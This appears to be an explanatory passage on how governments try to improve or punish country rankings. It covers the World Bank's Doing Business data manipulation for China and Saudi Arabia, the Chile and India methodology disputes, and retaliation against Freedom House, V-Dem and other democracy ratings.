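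### The case for teaching to the test

A government that reforms to improve its ranking may still do some good. The Economist points out that Doing Business was always meant to motivate governments as well as measure them, and credits it with helping to bring about real reforms in some big economies, including China. On this view, some loss of accuracy is acceptable if enough real reform comes with it.

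Simpler laws may also help where enforcement is weak. *Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010) found that in Africa the gap between law and practice grows with the formal burden of regulation, and that firms which escape the official costs still pay to avoid them. Kar and colleagues found that stricter rules go together with less compliance in states with very little administrative capacity. Cutting a requirement might therefore leave officials with fewer exemptions to sell. But these studies compare countries and don't show what happens when one country cuts its rules, and in the unnamed country that streamlined its permits, the bribe remained.

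An easy legal reform can also be a first step toward harder ones. The Independent Evaluation Group found that in many countries, agencies that governments had created or strengthened for Doing Business later took on broader or deeper reforms. Indonesia, for example, passed an Omnibus Law that modified more than 70 laws and went well beyond what the ranking measured, though it also weakened environmental screening. The evaluators could not know what these governments would have done without a ranking, but their cases show that easy reforms don't always crowd out harder ones.

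Whether a government keeps reforming after its score rises probably depends partly on whom the reforms are for. In Afghanistan, where the reform agenda never moved beyond Doing Business, the evaluators found that the government aimed its reforms largely at donors and potential foreign investors. If donors and investors look only at the score, the government has little reason to continue once the score has gone up.

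### Pressing the people who supply the answers

A government that gets contributors to change their answers can raise its score without even the on-paper reform that teaching to the test requires.

Some contact between governments and contributors is legitimate. Officials such as land registrars and customs officers were themselves contributors to Doing Business. A government can also reasonably tell a lawyer about a new rule the lawyer may not have heard of, but it should not tell the lawyer to report that permits now take ten days.

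Alfaro and colleagues learned of multiple cases in which governments had tried to manipulate scores by pressuring individual contributors. World Bank staff mentioned several countries where they believed officials had told contributors how to respond. The panel added that a government may not need to give instructions, because contributors who fear retaliation may adjust their answers anyway. Contributors could remain anonymous, but some let the Bank publish their names, and the panel couldn't establish whether governments had pressured only those contributors.

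A government often had few people to persuade. By the panel's figures, each topic in each country had just over seven contributors on average, but about 14 percent of these topics had only one or two. Governments also kept a central role in nominating contributors under the Bank's new manual.

The evidence for this pressure is credible but thin. The panel heard it second-hand, from staff who had reason to know but were partly reporting what they believed. The panel names no country and, as far as it knew, none of the cases was publicly documented. It had little information about how common these attempts were, and nobody has shown publicly how often they changed a score. The South China Morning Post's headline, *World Bank review finds 'pattern of government interference'*, is slightly stronger than the panel's phrase, a "pattern of government efforts to interfere".

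### Falsifying official statistics

Doing Business relied mainly on legal texts and contributors' answers, so governments had little to gain from falsifying official statistics. A ranking that used crime counts or budget figures would be more exposed to falsification, because the governments being scored produce those numbers.

Argentina is the best-known recent case of a country publishing doubtful national statistics, though the case did not involve a ranking. In February 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina for failing to provide accurate data on inflation and growth. Private economists were estimating inflation at about twice the official rate. There is strong evidence that the figures were wrong, but the case is little evidence of the influence of rankings, because understating inflation also reduced what Argentina owed on inflation-linked bonds.

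Companies have falsified figures under pressures closer to those of a ranking. Kar and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Esther Duflo and others of environmental audits, in which the pollution that firms reported bore very little relation to what they emitted. The reported figures clustered just below the legal limit. A government just short of a pass mark for aid has a similar incentive to falsify its figures, but that doesn't show that any government has done so. In Doing Business, the World Bank's own staff made the alterations that investigators traced.

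## How the World Bank's Doing Business rankings were altered and ended

World Bank staff altered data in the 2018 and 2020 editions of Doing Business, published in October 2017 and October 2019. Before this came to light, economists had complained for years that the Bank often changed how it calculated the ranking, a less serious problem that meant a country could rise or fall without changing any of its rules.

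### Disputes over ranks and methods

Some member governments wanted the Bank to stop ranking countries, and news reports in 2013 said China led this effort. That year an outside panel led by Trevor Manuel, a former South African finance minister, also advised the Bank to drop the overall ranks. According to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*, the panel worried that readers would mistake the ranking for a "one-size-fits-all template for development." Governments with disappointing ranks have an interest in abolishing them, but that doesn't weaken the panel's reasons.

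The Bank kept the ranks but followed the panel's advice to measure more things, such as the reliability of the electricity supply and whether the rules treat women differently. Morck and Shou (2018), in *On the Integrity of the "Ease of Doing Business" Indicators*, list eleven major changes to individual topics in the 2015, 2016 and 2017 editions. They asked Bank staff about every change and got a reasonable explanation each time. But the improvements made it harder to compare years, because the Bank often recalculated only the previous year's scores and left earlier years on the old method.

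### Chile under two presidents

On 12 January 2018 the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Paul Romer, the Bank's chief economist. He apologised to Chile and said that he couldn't defend the integrity of the process behind the method changes, and that the political motives of Bank staff might have tainted the ranking.

BloombergQuint's *Chile Weighs Impact of Controversy Over World Bank Ranking* reports that Chile ranked as high as 34th under Sebastián Piñera, a conservative, and as low as 57th under Michelle Bachelet, a socialist who governed before and after him. The World Bank (2018) replied that objective data aren't subject to political influence, but promised an external review. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, wrote to Chile's finance minister that Romer's view was not the management's. Four days after the interview appeared, Romer withdrew the charge,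 writing on his blog that he had seen no sign of manipulation. He resigned later that month.

Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa, researchers at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, checked the pattern he had described. In *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, they rebuilt the rankings from 2006 to 2018 using the same indicators and countries throughout. Most of Chile's rise and fall disappeared. For most other countries, the official and rebuilt ranks were much closer together than Chile's.

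Sandefur and Wadhwa doubted that anyone had plotted against Bachelet. They worried that the people choosing the method could see how it would affect each country's rank. They argued that the team would surely have looked at the method again if an innocent change had moved Chile up to first place, yet it apparently accepted one that moved Chile down to 57th. Results can influence the choice of method even when nobody intends to favour or punish a government.

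In March 2018 the World Bank (2018) announced that Randall Morck, a finance professor at the University of Alberta, had begun the external audit. He and his colleague James Shou obtained the questionnaires and computer records for Chile and twelve other economies, which they chose because method changes had affected them strongly. They compared the questionnaire answers with those in the Bank's database, then recalculated the scores by hand, and found no discrepancies.

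Morck and Shou also measured what the method changes had done to Chile. These are some of their figures for the 2015 edition, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Chile, old method | Chile, new method | Chile's change | Average change, all economies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Getting credit | 68.8 | 50.0 | −18.8 | −11.9 |
| Protecting minority investors | 66.7 | 60.0 | −6.7 | −1.3 |
| Resolving insolvency | 31.5 | 47.0 | +15.5 | +4.2 |
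| Overall score | 72.8 | 71.8 | −1.0 | −0.9 |

Method changes had large effects on Chile's scores for individual topics, but these nearly cancelled out in its overall score. Relative to the average economy, the changes lowered Chile's overall score by 0.1 points in the 2015 edition, raised it by 0.1 in 2016 and lowered it by 0.4 in 2017, so any attempt to use them against Chile would have had very little effect.

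This contradicts Sandefur and Wadhwa less than it seems to. Chile's rank depended on countries with similar scores, not on the world average, and a few tenths of a point could move it several places. The audit also covered only editions from 2015 on, so it couldn't test the earlier part of the pattern, under Bachelet's first government and most of Piñera's.

In July the World Bank (2018) said the audit clearly showed that all Doing Business staff had acted with integrity. This went well beyond the evidence, because Morck and Shou had checked nothing later than the 2017 edition. The 2018 edition, which contained the altered data for China, had already been out for eight months. They had also reasoned that the Bank's layers of review made it "exceedingly improbable" that anyone could manipulate a single country's results.

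### India's thirty places

India's celebrated rise from 130th to 100th also came in the 2018 edition. Sandefur and Wadhwa estimated in two ways how far India would have risen if the Bank had never changed its method.

They first dropped every indicator that the Bank had added over the years. Sandefur said in an interview for The Quint's *Ease of doing business India rankings due to changed methodology* that India would then have risen five places, from about 119th to 114th, instead of thirty.

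Some readers objected that this threw away useful new information. So Sandefur and Wadhwa kept every indicator and joined the old and new series together, as they explained in a post for the Center for Global Development. When the Bank changed how it scored access to credit, it published India's score for one year under both methods, 81.25 under the old one and 65 under the new one. The ratio is

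81.25 / 65 = 1.25

They multiplied India's credit score in every later year by 1.25, so a score of 70 became 87.5 and the change of method no longer looked like a sudden fall. After making similar adjustments wherever the method had changed, they again found only a modest rise for India.

Joining the series like this assumes that the ratio between the two methods' scores stays the same as a country reforms. That can't be quite right, because any new score above 80 would convert to more than 100. But the two approaches have different weaknesses and gave much the same answer, so the result probably doesn't depend on this assumption.

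Shanta Devarajan, then the Bank's senior director for development economics, replied in the World Bank's *Wrong criticisms of Doing Business* that the Bank had consulted widely before changing the method, and that it discouraged comparing ranks across those changes. He also pointed out that India had carried out eight reforms in a single year, which only two other countries had managed.

Devarajan answered one part of the criticism well. Sandefur and Wadhwa had attributed the changes in India's rank mostly to new countries joining the list. He replied that the Bank had added only one country in four years, Somalia, which ranked last and so couldn't have affected India's rank.

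Changes in method don't directly explain the jump either, because the Bank made no major ones between the 2017 and 2018 editions. The recalculations seem to show that India's reforms raised its rank by about thirty places with one set of indicators and about five with another, because many countries had similar scores. Dropping the newer indicators would also have removed the effect of any reforms India had made in the areas they covered.

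Sandefur accepted that India had reformed, but he showed in a further post for the Center for Global Development that the Bank had revised India's 2017 score from 55.27 to 56.05 after publishing it. On the revised data, India would have ranked 123rd in 2017, not 130th. So seven of the thirty places India gained came from comparing a new result with an old one that the Bank had already corrected. This is the most solid finding in the dispute, because it uses only the Bank's own numbers and no assumptions about how to join them.

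### How China returned to 78th place

The arguments over Chile and India were about methods that the Bank applied to every country. In China's case, staff changed one country's data.

Machen and colleagues, of the law firm WilmerHale, reconstructed the events from emails, building-access records and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees. The Bank was seeking a $13 billion capital increase from its shareholders, according to Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship 'doing business' report after investigation*. China, the third-largest shareholder, wanted more power as part of the deal. Georgieva told investigators that the Bank would have been in "very deep trouble" if the capital campaign had missed its goals.

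From May 2017, senior Chinese officials complained to Jim Yong Kim, the Bank's president, and others that China's rank of 78th didn't reflect its reforms. Kim told them the method might need updating, but encouraged them to make reforms that would count under the existing one. He said he gave this answer to every government that complained. In September, China's representative on the Bank's board told staff that everyone would be relieved if the rank improved.

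On 11 October the senior director for development economics sent Kim's office the final ranks, with China in 85th place. Machen and colleagues don't name this director, but Romer identifies him as Devarajan in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*. Three days later one of Kim's aides asked whether there was a plan to deal with China's "chronic complaint". That evening a senior Chinese official had dinner with Georgieva and told her she was responsible for ensuring that the report acknowledged China's reforms.

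On 16 October a Doing Business manager approved the report for printing. That evening Kim's chief of staff called a meeting for the next day.

On 17 October Kim's aides discussed with the report's managers how to raise China's rank. They considered adding data from Hong Kong or Taiwan, which Doing Business ranked separately, in 5th and 15th place. According to one manager, the team's leaders replied that China's data were accurate and that the Bank should publish them. The aides told them to test the effect of adding Hong Kong anyway.

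By 18 October the team had found that China would rank 70th if Hong Kong's data were included. An aide asked about adding Macao too, but the team didn't collect data there. Georgieva took charge that afternoon. For political reasons, she ruled out using Hong Kong's data, and she criticised the Bank's country director for mismanaging its relationship with China. When a manager suggested counting only the higher-scoring city, Beijing or Shanghai, instead of averaging the two, she asked for a test.

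On 19 October the senior director reported that this wouldn't work, because the same rule would also raise the scores of competing countries. Romer suspects staff may have proposed it as passive resistance, knowing it would fail. The senior director recommended going back to "Plan A", which was to publish the real numbers and explain why China had slipped.

The team's leaders instead worked with Simeon Djankov, an adviser to Georgieva who had helped found Doing Business. They looked for debatable entries that they could change without affecting other countries' results. A Chinese law on secured lending met both conditions, because experts disagreed about its effect and no other country had one like it. The team gave China more credit for the law and also changed China's entries for starting a business and paying taxes. The three changes put China back in 78th place. Djankov replied, "Excellent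 work," and told them to go ahead with publication.

On 20 October the senior director told Georgieva that he could "live with" the solution. She told him to wrap it up and come to her office. He said she thanked him there for doing his "bit for multilateralism", which he understood to mean not angering China during the negotiations. The following weekend Georgieva went to a Doing Business manager's home to collect a printed copy of the report, and thanked the manager for helping to resolve the problem. The Bank published it on 31 October.

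Machen and colleagues don't accuse Chinese officials of misconduct. They say governments often took a keen and legitimate interest in their ranks. Their account doesn't depend on any threat or bribe from Beijing, because the Bank's leaders knew what China wanted, and they needed its support.

### Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Azerbaijan

By 2019 Djankov was running the department that produced Doing Business. Machen and colleagues found no evidence that the president's office or the board took part in the changes to the 2020 edition.

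Besides the ranking, the Bank published a list of the countries that had improved most. In August 2019 the draft list had Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. According to Machen and colleagues, Djankov told the team to find a way to remove Jordan from first place. He sent an employee to Jordan to check some of its reforms, but the employee reported that the data were correct.

The team then looked for ways to lift Saudi Arabia above Jordan. On 30 September they raised the Saudi legal rights score from 3 to 4 and reduced the recorded time needed to comply with a new value-added tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so they changed its data too. The Taipei Times (2020) reports that this change didn't affect the Emirates' rank of 16th, but that with correct data Saudi Arabia would not have been the top improver.

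Djankov told the investigators that two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East department had suggested moving Jordan out of first place, because they thought the ranking couldn't be right when the country was in an economic crisis. Both officials denied suggesting this. The crisis would have been a poor reason anyway, because a country can improve its business regulations during one.

Djankov suspected Azerbaijan's government of influencing contributors. The team checked and confirmed the large majority of the country's reforms, but on Djankov's orders it did not count reforms in three topics. This lowered Azerbaijan's score by nearly two points and removed the country from the list of top improvers.

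Djankov also brought forward a change in how the Bank scored protection for minority investors, after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The change also affected many other countries. The Bank's managers later called it technically sound, but said it had come too late in the process and without enough consultation.

Djankov's suspicion of Azerbaijan was plausible, since staff believed that several governments had told contributors how to answer. He defended his decision by citing the "Uzbekistan Protocol", an unwritten rule that let the team withhold credit for suspect reforms, but some colleagues said they knew of no such rule. One manager said that when the team had held back Uzbekistan's reforms in the past, several senior officials had made the decision together. Without a written standard of evidence, neither Djankov nor the staff had a good way to show whether he was following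 the rules.

### Why staff complied and the controls failed

The World Bank's internal auditors interviewed 15 of the about 60 members of the Doing Business team. Nine said they had been pressured, directly or indirectly, to manipulate data, and eight of the nine said they had done so. Those eight were the same people who had reported the irregularities in June 2020. These proportions may not hold for the whole team.

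Staff who worked on the 2018 edition understood that the orders came from the top of the Bank and feared they would lose their jobs if they refused. During work on the 2020 edition, according to Machen and colleagues, Djankov told a team meeting that he had connections in the Bank's ethics office and would find out if anyone complained about him. Some employees had short-term contracts and could have lost their right to live in the United States if the Bank didn't renew them. Permanent staff were also afraid, and several said they had lost promotions or supervisory duties after refusing to do what Djankov wanted.

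According to Romer, Djankov left the Bank in April 2020. That month, after anonymous complaints in a staff survey, the acting chief economist asked the team to report any pressure they had experienced, and two months later they did. This suggests that many of them had known the changes were wrong and had waited until it was safe to say so.

The changes were easy to make because the Bank's procedures let staff edit the data even after circulating the draft internally for comment. The auditors counted 112 of these late changes: 53 in the 2018 edition, 20 in 2019 and 39 in 2020. None had documented approval from the department's managers.

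Most of the 112 late changes may have been ordinary corrections. The auditors found that only nine lacked a properly documented reason, and these were the nine irregularities that staff later reported. A search for late changes without a good written reason would therefore have found exactly those nine. But this check might have failed if staff had expected it, because the team had deliberately chosen entries for China that it could defend.

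Eleven people, including analysts and IT staff, could unlock a country's data after it had passed review. The database didn't alert managers when this happened or keep a record of it. The software also didn't enforce the three layers of review, though enforcing them probably wouldn't have been enough. Five of the irregular changes went through all three layers, and additional reviewers offer little protection when they all fear the same boss.

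### Selling advice to ranked governments

The Bank sold advice to governments it also ranked. Through its Reimbursable Advisory Services programme, middle- and high-income countries pay for analysis and guidance, including on the regulations that Doing Business scored. Most of the employees who spoke to Machen and colleagues brought up this conflict of interest.

The Bank's paid advice to governments created financial and reputational conflicts of interest. A government that pays for advice on climbing a ranking may expect to climb, and the Bank may want to keep the contract. The Bank could also present a client's rise in the ranking as proof that its advice worked, so even employees with no interest in the fees had a reason to want good results for clients. Members of the Doing Business team said that colleagues who advised governments had lobbied them to recognise those governments' reforms.

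Both problems may have affected the Saudi case. Machen and colleagues think the change was probably meant partly to reward Saudi Arabia for its role at the Bank, including its large advisory contracts. First place would also have seemed to justify what the Saudis had spent. Djankov also had a more personal reason, because in January 2019 he had given a speech in Saudi Arabia predicting that the Bank's advice would bring significant gains in Doing Business.

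After the 2018 edition, the Bank's leaders also worked with Chinese officials on advisory projects to improve China's results. Machen and colleagues warn that such arrangements can look like a "pay-to-play scheme". The evidence shows a strong motive for such a deal, but they don't report finding any contract in which a government bought a better rank.

The conflict would have been a problem even if nobody had changed any data. If a paying client rose in the ranking, outsiders would have found it hard to tell whether the Bank had given it good advice or wanted to please it. Sandefur and Wadhwa had complained in January 2018, citing two colleagues, that the barrier between the Bank's lending and its research was too weak. The Bank later stopped Doing Business employees from advising governments on the indicators, though several of those employees told the investigators that such conflicts were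 impossible to avoid.

### What the people involved said

Kim confirmed that he had asked his staff to find out where China was going to rank. He vaguely remembered talk of adding data from Hong Kong, Taiwan or Macao, and thought it was probably a joke. He suggested that his aides might have taken his wish for information as an instruction, but thought it unlikely that they had acted on their own. Machen and colleagues found no proof that he had ordered any improper change. They concluded that his aides were probably trying to produce the result they believed he wanted.

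Djankov said he had played no part in revising the 2018 edition. He said he couldn't remember the email in which he approved its publication and that he had been in London for most of the period, but building-access records show him in the Bank's Washington offices. His denial is hard to believe because it conflicts with his own email and his colleagues' testimony.

Georgieva had become managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank's sister institution, in October 2019. In a statement published by the IMF (2021), she said she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her role. International Business Times' *IMF chief says she did not pressure anyone* reports that a week later she denied pressuring anyone to alter a report and denied that there had been any deal over the Bank's funding. NDTV's *IMF Chief Accuses Former World Bank President's Office Of Manipulation*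 reports that she blamed Kim's office and said she had intervened to block the plan to use Hong Kong's data.

Machen and colleagues agree that she rejected the Hong Kong plan. She denied that she then asked Djankov to get involved, but the senior director and the leaders of the Doing Business team said she had, and the investigators believed them.

The emails show that Georgieva knew staff had found a "technical solution" and that she wanted the matter finished. They don't show on their own that she knew the solution broke the ranking's rules. On that point, the case against her depends more on testimony from people who had helped make or approve the changes and had a reason to blame someone above them. But if the investigators are right about the meeting on 18 October, she had asked for ways to raise one country's rank after the results were final. It's hard to see how anyone could do that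 and keep the ranking impartial.

In October 2021 the IMF's executive board considered whether Georgieva should stay. It held two long discussions with the investigators and two with her, according to the statement bm.ge reproduced. *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* (Kurtenbach, 2021) reports that the board expressed full confidence in her and said its review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role. That wording leaves open whether she had done anything wrong. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2021) of a call between Georgieva and Janet Yellen, the US treasury secretary, still described the issues as serious. The IMF (2022) later issued a statement on a review of its institutional safeguards.

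WilmerHale was also running a separate inquiry into possible misconduct by Bank staff. The Bretton Woods Project's *Death of Doing Business report greatly exaggerated* (2021) noted that the inquiry's findings would go to the Bank's human resources department, not to the board. The Bank doesn't appear to have made the outcome public.

### The end of Doing Business

After the irregularities came to light, the Bank paused Doing Business and only later closed it. On 27 August 2020 the World Bank (2020) announced that it was pausing publication while it reviewed the last five editions. On 16 December it published corrections for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, but not for Chile or India. At that point the World Bank (2020) still intended to publish the 2021 edition in the coming months.

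Staff had made only nine irregular changes across the two editions, very few for a project of that size. The Bank could have corrected those entries and continued the rankings if accuracy had been the only concern. But its managers had shown that they could change a country's result for reasons unrelated to its regulations, and readers could not check whether they would do it again.

On 16 September 2021 the Bank's board released the WilmerHale report. The same day, the World Bank (2021) announced that its management had decided to discontinue Doing Business. The Bank cited the new findings and the earlier reviews and audits, and promised a different approach to assessing business conditions, which became Business Ready.

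Bretton Woods Project, a longstanding opponent of Doing Business that monitors the World Bank and the IMF, complained that the planned replacement did not address the Bank's "undemocratic governance" or its bias towards private business. The World Bank kept an archive of the historical Doing Business data online, with the irregular entries corrected.

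## How governments retaliate against democracy ratings

World Bank staff changed Doing Business data because their superiors wanted to please governments with power over the Bank. Most governments have no such power over Freedom House or V-Dem. They also have more reason to dislike these ratings than Doing Business, because improving a score usually requires giving up some power. When the rating is bad, many governments instead retaliate against the organization that produced it.

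The mildest response is a hostile press statement. Governments have also lobbied the producers of ratings, backed rival indices, sanctioned staff, banned organisations and withdrawn funding. The harsher measures have not been more effective at changing scores. Governments once got an index dropped at the United Nations through complaints alone.

### India's public rebuttals

In March 2021 Freedom House lowered India's score from 71 to 67 and its status from Free to Partly Free. On 5 March India's Ministry of Information and Broadcasting called the report "misleading, incorrect and misplaced" and answered it point by point. The ministry noted that parties opposed to the national government ran many of India's states, after elections organised by an independent commission. It defended internet shutdowns as temporary and subject to safeguards. Amnesty International had stopped work in India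 after the authorities froze its bank accounts, and the ministry said the organisation had broken the law on foreign donations.

A spokesperson for India's foreign ministry attacked Freedom House's competence, saying its political judgements were "as inaccurate and distorted as their maps", a reference to the way Freedom House shows Kashmir.

Days later V-Dem reclassified India as an "electoral autocracy", its term for a country that holds multiparty elections without enough freedom or fairness to count as a democracy. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, dismissed such critics as "self-appointed custodians of the world" who couldn't bear that India wasn't looking for their approval.

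The rebuttals did little harm to Freedom House or V-Dem, and neither backed down. Freedom House gave India 66 points the following year, and V-Dem kept its label for the country. This doesn't show that the ratings are unbiased. The ministry's reply was more useful than Jaishankar's because it made specific claims that Freedom House and its readers could check.

### Lobbying and the UN's Human Freedom Index

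Lobbying is mostly private, so outsiders rarely learn about it unless one side talks. Indian newspapers reported in 2021 that the government had offered official data to the Economist Intelligence Unit, a British company that publishes a yearly democracy index, and that the company had declined. Offering data is fairly innocent and could correct mistakes, but it could also steer a ratings producer towards figures that suit the government.

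The Human Freedom Index shows what lobbying can do when the governments being scored also oversee the organization that scores them. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) published it in its 1991 *Human Development Report*. The index gave 88 countries a score out of 40, with one point for each right or freedom they respected. Sweden and Denmark came first with 38 points, and Iraq came last with none.

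Developing countries objected through the Group of 77, their bloc at the UN. They didn't think a UN agency should grade its members' politics, and they worried that donors would tie aid to the grades. UNDP was supervised by a council of member states and needed governments' cooperation to work in their countries. In 1992 it tried a new political freedom index but published no scores for individual countries, and after that it gave up on the idea.

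The governments had a reasonable complaint about the data. UNDP had taken the scores from a guide by one British author, Charles Humana, with information from around 1985, so it graded Eastern European countries on communist governments that had since fallen. UNDP later explained that both indices rested on judgements that readers couldn't examine. These flaws make it hard to say how much of UNDP's retreat was political. But poor data would have been a reason to find better data, and it doesn't explain why UNDP withheld the countries' scores in 1992. UNDP's Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income, also drew criticism, and UNDP still publishes it.

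### Rival indices

A government that can't change a rating may set up or sponsor a rival ranking, called a counter-index. In November 2022 Sanjeev Sanyal and Aakanksha Arora, who worked for the Indian prime minister's council of economic advisers, published a paper on why India did poorly in indices based on expert opinion. They recommended that Indian think tanks produce such indices for the whole world, to break what they called the monopoly of a few Western institutions.

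In March 2024 Al Jazeera reported that the Indian government had approached the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank that works closely with it, to develop a democracy index. The report relied on unnamed people who knew about the talks, one of whom expected the index soon. The foundation doesn't seem to have published it. There is decent evidence that officials wanted an index of their own, but none about how well it would have worked.

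An older example comes from Russia, where scholars at MGIMO, the foreign ministry's university in Moscow, published a *Political Atlas of the Modern World* in 2007. It scored 192 countries on five indices, including one for the institutional foundations of democracy. The atlas was a serious academic project, but it never had nearly as much influence abroad as Freedom House. This fits Kelley and Simmons' argument that a ranking's power depends on how credible its audience finds the producer.

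China's government has mostly responded by disputing the definition of democracy. In December 2021, just before the United States hosted a summit of democracies, it published a white paper called *China: Democracy That Works* and a separate report on the failings of American democracy, neither of which ranked countries. They may have been aimed more at people who already distrusted Western ratings than at foreign investors or diplomats, and a government doesn't need a well-designed index for that audience.

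### Chinese sanctions and a Russian ban

On 2 December 2019 China's foreign ministry announced sanctions on five American organisations, including Freedom House and Human Rights Watch. It said they bore much of the responsibility for the unrest in Hong Kong, where mass protests had gone on for months. On 10 August 2020 it sanctioned 11 Americans for their conduct over Hong Kong. They included Freedom House's president, Michael Abramowitz, and several members of Congress, among them Senator Marco Rubio.

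Freedom House had given China very low scores for decades, but the scores don't seem to have prompted either decision. The first came five days after the United States enacted a law supporting the Hong Kong protesters, and the second came three days after the United States sanctioned Chinese and Hong Kong officials. China was retaliating against the US government and used the organisations as convenient targets.

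The ministry didn't explain what the 2019 sanctions involved. Hong Kong refused entry to the head of Human Rights Watch the next month, so the practical effects probably included a loss of access. An organisation with offices and staff in China would have had much more to lose. Freedom House scored China 10 out of 100 in its 2020 edition and 9 in 2021, and its *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) still puts it at 9.

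Russia went further on 7 May 2024, when its prosecutor general declared Freedom House an "undesirable organisation". A 2015 law lets prosecutors apply this label to foreign groups they consider a threat to the constitutional order, defence or security. A group with the label must stop all work in Russia. Anyone who takes part in its activities risks a fine for a first offence and up to four years in prison for a repeat offence, and organisers risk up to six years.

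The ban changed little for Freedom House's staff in Washington, but it matters much more to a lawyer or journalist in Russia who might have answered their questions. Freedom House lowered Russia's score from 13 points to 12 in the next edition and has left it there, so the ban did not make it more lenient. The ban might still make the rating less accurate, because a ratings organization that loses its sources inside a country has to rely more on exiles and news reports. But Russia's score is already so low that subtle errors are unlikely to change it much.

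### Why Freedom House lost its US government money

Freedom House's largest financial loss came from its own government. Chen reported for Reuters that US government grants brought the organisation $80 million in 2024, or 88 percent of its revenue. Most of the work they funded was unrelated to ratings. Freedom House ran projects in more than 140 countries, such as emergency help for activists and journalists in danger.

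On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, President Donald Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid while officials reviewed every programme. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Reevaluating and Realigning United States Foreign Aid* (2025), does not mention Freedom House and justifies the pause on the grounds that the aid "industry and bureaucracy" did not serve American interests and were often "antithetical to American values."

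Freedom House says the freeze eventually ended more than 80 percent of its programmes. LayoffTracker's *Freedom House Inc layoffs in 2025*, which compiles official notices, lists 106 job losses in Washington in April and May 2025.

The US score of 81 can't have caused any of this, since Freedom House published it 14 months after the order. The freeze also hit dozens of groups that don't publish ratings. One was China Labor Watch, a small New York organisation that investigates factories and had been getting about 90 percent of its budget from the US government.

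Freedom House lowered its score for the United States during Trump's first term, from 89 points in its 2017 edition to 83 in 2021. There is no sign that any resentment officials felt about this influenced the freeze, and a grudge against one organisation is a poor explanation for stopping almost all foreign aid.

But the cuts weren't politically neutral. Trump described USAID, the main US aid agency, as run by "radical lunatics." In an April 2025 State Department post on his reorganisation of the department, Rubio, by then secretary of state, accused its democracy and human rights bureau of becoming a platform for "left-wing activists" with vendettas against conservative leaders in Poland, Hungary and Brazil. Carothers (2026), a specialist in democracy aid at the Carnegie Endowment, describes a broader reversal in which the administration abandoned support for democracy abroad and took up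 several "pro-autocratic" policies.

The best explanation is that the administration wanted to cut foreign aid in general and disliked democracy promotion in particular, and Freedom House depended on both. Officials' reasons for ending each grant are harder to establish, because the original order only set up the review.

The effect on Freedom House's publications depended on how each one was funded:

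| Publication | What it lost | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freedom in the World, the global rating | No grant, but some general funds and shared staff | Shorter reports on many countries in the 2025 edition |
| Freedom on the Net, on internet freedom in 72 countries | A State Department grant worth half its budget | A new edition in November 2025 |
| China Dissent Monitor, a database of protests | Its US government funding | Website offline for several months, back in June 2025 |
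| Nations in Transit, on formerly communist countries | All of its funding | Production stopped |

Freedom in the World survived the grant cuts because it took no government money. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026 Acknowledgements* (2026) names private donors, including the Dutch Postcode Lottery, Google and Meta. But separate funding protected the rating only partly, because it shared employees with projects that had lost their grants, and managers took general funds from it to cover the organisation's other costs. Freedom House's chief executive and research director also acknowledged in a HeraldNet opinion article, *It's a free country* (2026), that the cuts had affected the organisation.

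In September 2025, after the cuts, Freedom House announced that the Kettering Foundation, an American charity, had pledged several years of support for Freedom in the World. The 2026 edition still covered 195 countries and 13 territories.

Nations in Transit fared worst, though nobody had to object to any of its scores. Cutting a rating producer's grants does more damage than sanctioning its president, and a government that wants to silence a rating can present the cut as a budget decision. Outsiders would then struggle to prove retaliation, just as it is hard to rule out every political motive in the American case.

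### How Washington reacted to the 2026 ratings

The score of 81 was the lowest for the United States since Freedom House introduced its 100-point scale in 2002. The country report in Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives the United States 32 of 40 points for political rights and 49 of 60 for civil liberties. The score fell three points because of gridlock in Congress, growing claims of presidential power, threats and reprisals over nonviolent speech, and weaker safeguards against corruption.

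Digital Journal's *US earns its lowest-ever score on freedom index*, an AFP report, notes that the United States scored the same as South Africa and lower than South Korea and Panama. The latest drop, of three points, is modest. The country had already lost nine points since 2005, when it scored 93, under presidents of both parties.

The administration doesn't appear to have responded publicly to Freedom House, but it did respond to V-Dem, which published its much steeper downgrade the same week. White House spokeswoman Olivia Wales told NPR that V-Dem's conclusion was ridiculous and that the institute was "irrelevant" and "blatantly biased". She praised Trump as a defender of democracy who had been more open with the public than any previous president.

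V-Dem's director, Staffan Lindberg, said the administration had concentrated power in the presidency, overstepped laws, bypassed Congress and attacked the press. Wales's quoted reply addressed only the charge about the press, and only loosely, by saying that Trump's return had saved the old media from going out of business. India's information ministry gave Freedom House a much fuller answer in 2021.

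The White House may have reacted to V-Dem and not to Freedom House because V-Dem's finding was more dramatic. Lindberg said the United States was moving towards dictatorship, while Freedom House still rated it Free. NPR covered both reports in the same story, so journalists may also have asked about V-Dem first.

A press freedom ranking got a similar response. After the Paris-based group Reporters Without Borders lowered the United States by seven places, White House spokesman Davis Ingle accused it of a "false and desperate narrative". He said such claims were the reason Americans had lost trust in the media, according to TheWrap's *US Drops 7 Spots in Reporters Without Borders’ Press Freedom Report*.

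International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm that supports democracy, published its *Global Democracy Report* on 15 September 2026. In the report, nearly half of the 30 indicators for the United States had fallen to their lowest levels since the data began in 1975, including those for judicial independence and freedom of the press. The US government does not seem to have replied.

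The United States decided to leave International IDEA before the September report came out, so the withdrawal could not have been punishment for it. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered a withdrawal from 66 international bodies, and International IDEA is on the list published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026).

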